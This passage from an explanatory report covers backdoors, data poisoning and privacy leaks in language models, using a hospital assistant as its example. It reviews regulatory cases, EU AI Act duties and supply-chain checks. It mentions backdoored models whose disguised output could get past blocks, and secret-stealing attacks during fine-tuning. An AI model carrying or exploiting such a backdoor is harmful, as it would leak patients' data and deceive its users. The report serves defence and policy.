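Pretraining data was also part of the problem. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), more than 99% of it came from publicly accessible sources, including social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health and about each other. OpenAI has since built a tool that masks more kinds of personal detail and has decided to retire both models. It also says it doesn't train on business customers' data by default, which would include a hospital's data if the hospital used its models through a business service.

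The oldest of the three cases concerns ScatterLab, the South Korean developer of the chatbot Iruda. ScatterLab used KakaoTalk messages that it had collected through two of its other apps, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data* (Lee, 2021) reported that the company had used 9.4 billion chats from about 600,000 people without their consent. The regulator fined it 103.3 million won ($93,000).

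The third case is a 2024 inspection of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Naver and Wrtn, the companies listed in MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft among AI firms asked to improve privacy measures* (2024). The secret-stealing paper says the regulator found identity and credit card numbers in all six companies' training data. The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Recommends Improvements to 6 AI Companies* reports only that such numbers "could be included" in the data. It adds that developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta weren't doing enough to remove them beforehand.

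These cases show how hard it is to undo the use of private data, though none involved a backdoor. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it often can't delete personal information from an existing model, but it can sometimes block the information from appearing in replies. Blocked information would still be in the weights, and a backdoor that disguised its output might get past the block. South Korea's regulator went further and ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that calculated customers' financial scores, because the data behind it had come from users who hadn't consented (PIPC, 2025). That model wasn't a language model, but a hospital could lose its assistant if its supplier received a similar order.

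### What the law requires in December 2026

NIST's voluntary taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives buyers and suppliers a shared vocabulary. The guidance on AI data security that the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published in May 2025 is also voluntary. It recommends tracking where data came from and signing trusted versions of it.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the provision that deals most directly with backdoors doesn't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 15*, the official text of that provision, sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. Where appropriate, these systems must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and attacks on confidentiality. A hospital system that decides which emergency patients to treat first would be high-risk, but an assistant that only books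 appointments probably wouldn't be.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A public hospital could therefore run a high-risk system for more than three years before the poisoning rule applied to it.

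Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a hospital that turned a general chatbot into a high-risk system would become its "provider", the Act's word for whoever is legally responsible for an AI system. The original supplier must then give the hospital technical documents, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failures. The supplier can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and even a supplier that has these duties can't disclose a backdoor it doesn't know about.

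Companies that develop general-purpose models, including the large language models behind most assistants, already have their own duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) dates these from August 2025, with special rules for older models. Developers must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. This exemption doesn't cover the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, their developers must also test them against attacks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect both the models and the computers they run on.

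| Rule | Who must follow it | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Legal providers of high-risk systems | Measures against poisoning and leaks | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 25 | The same providers and their suppliers | Sharing information and access | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Documentation and a summary of training content | Applies |
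| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | Applies |
| Canadian privacy laws | Organisations that handle personal information commercially | Consent, appropriate purposes and limits on retention | Apply |
| NIST taxonomy and agency guidance | Nobody | Voluntary advice | Available |

Data-protection law applies alongside the AI Act. In December 2024, the EU's data-protection regulators concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. They also concluded that an organisation deploying such a model should check whether the developer used that data lawfully. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patients' messages should therefore be prepared to treat the finished weights as patient data and control who can copy them just as carefully.

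Privacy regulators have different enforcement powers. In Canada, the federal regulator can only make recommendations, whereas provincial regulators can issue orders. In South Korea, a bill passed in August creates a legal basis for using personal information to develop AI in the public interest, according to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026). More of that information may then end up in training data, which would make good filtering and access controls even more important.

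### Who is best placed to prevent harm

The provider is best placed to keep a backdoor out of the original model, because nobody else can check all of the training data or supervise the employees who handle it. Any other company that fine-tunes or converts the model takes on the same responsibility for its own changes.

A public model library is best placed to stop altered copies from spreading. Every upload passes through it, so it could check whether a copy bearing a well-known developer's name also has that developer's signature. It could also run model code in an isolated environment. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning* cites a survey of five platforms where more than 45,000 repositories contain code that runs automatically when someone loads the model, and the paper reports that none of the platforms isolates this code. A company that runs models for customers is responsible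 for protecting customers' requests from the kind of theft that Moore's team found.

The hospital knows the least about the model but decides which records the model can access and which records to use for fine-tuning. It should therefore restrict both sets of records, even if it trusts the provider.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, points out that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the AI Act. The hospital might buy its assistant from a software company that fine-tuned another company's model. A third company might have converted the model to another format, and a fourth might run it on its servers. Each could assume that another had checked for backdoors. To avoid this, the hospital can ask the software company to name everyone who changed the weights or code, and to provide the hashes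 of the file each one received and the file it passed on. If one company's outgoing hash doesn't match the next company's incoming one, somebody changed the file in between.

For high-risk systems, Article 25 will require a written agreement about the information and technical access that suppliers must provide. The European Commission's AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms. The hospital doesn't have to wait for either. It can already ask for:

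- a fixed model version, with notice before any change
- a ban on training with its data, and a date for deleting stored requests
- permission to test the model for backdoors and publish what it finds
- prompt notice of a suspected backdoor or stolen signing key, even before the supplier has confirmed it
- access to the relevant training records and logs after an incident

A contract can give a supplier a financial reason to be careful, but it can't undo a leak of private information, such as a patient's diagnosis. It also offers little protection if the supplier is an anonymous account that uploaded a free model.

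### Open weights

The main security argument for publishing a model's weights is that outsiders can inspect them and warn the model's users if they find a backdoor. Users of a closed model depend on the provider to report any backdoor it finds. A hospital that uses an open model can also keep it unchanged for years.

The argument against open models is that the same freedom helps attackers. Anyone with an account can upload an altered copy, and Wen, Marchyok and colleagues note that users don't usually inspect weights before loading them. A provider can replace a faulty closed model for all its customers at once, but it can't recall every copy of an open one.

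Being able to inspect a model also helps only if somebody does so, and today's scanners miss some backdoors. For patient records, a hospital seems better off downloading an open model from its original developer, checking the developer's signature and running the model on its own machines than using a specialised copy from a stranger. Whether this is safer than using a closed model depends partly on the hospital's staff. A hospital with nobody to install security updates or read the logs might be safer with a closed model from a provider that accepts the contract terms above.
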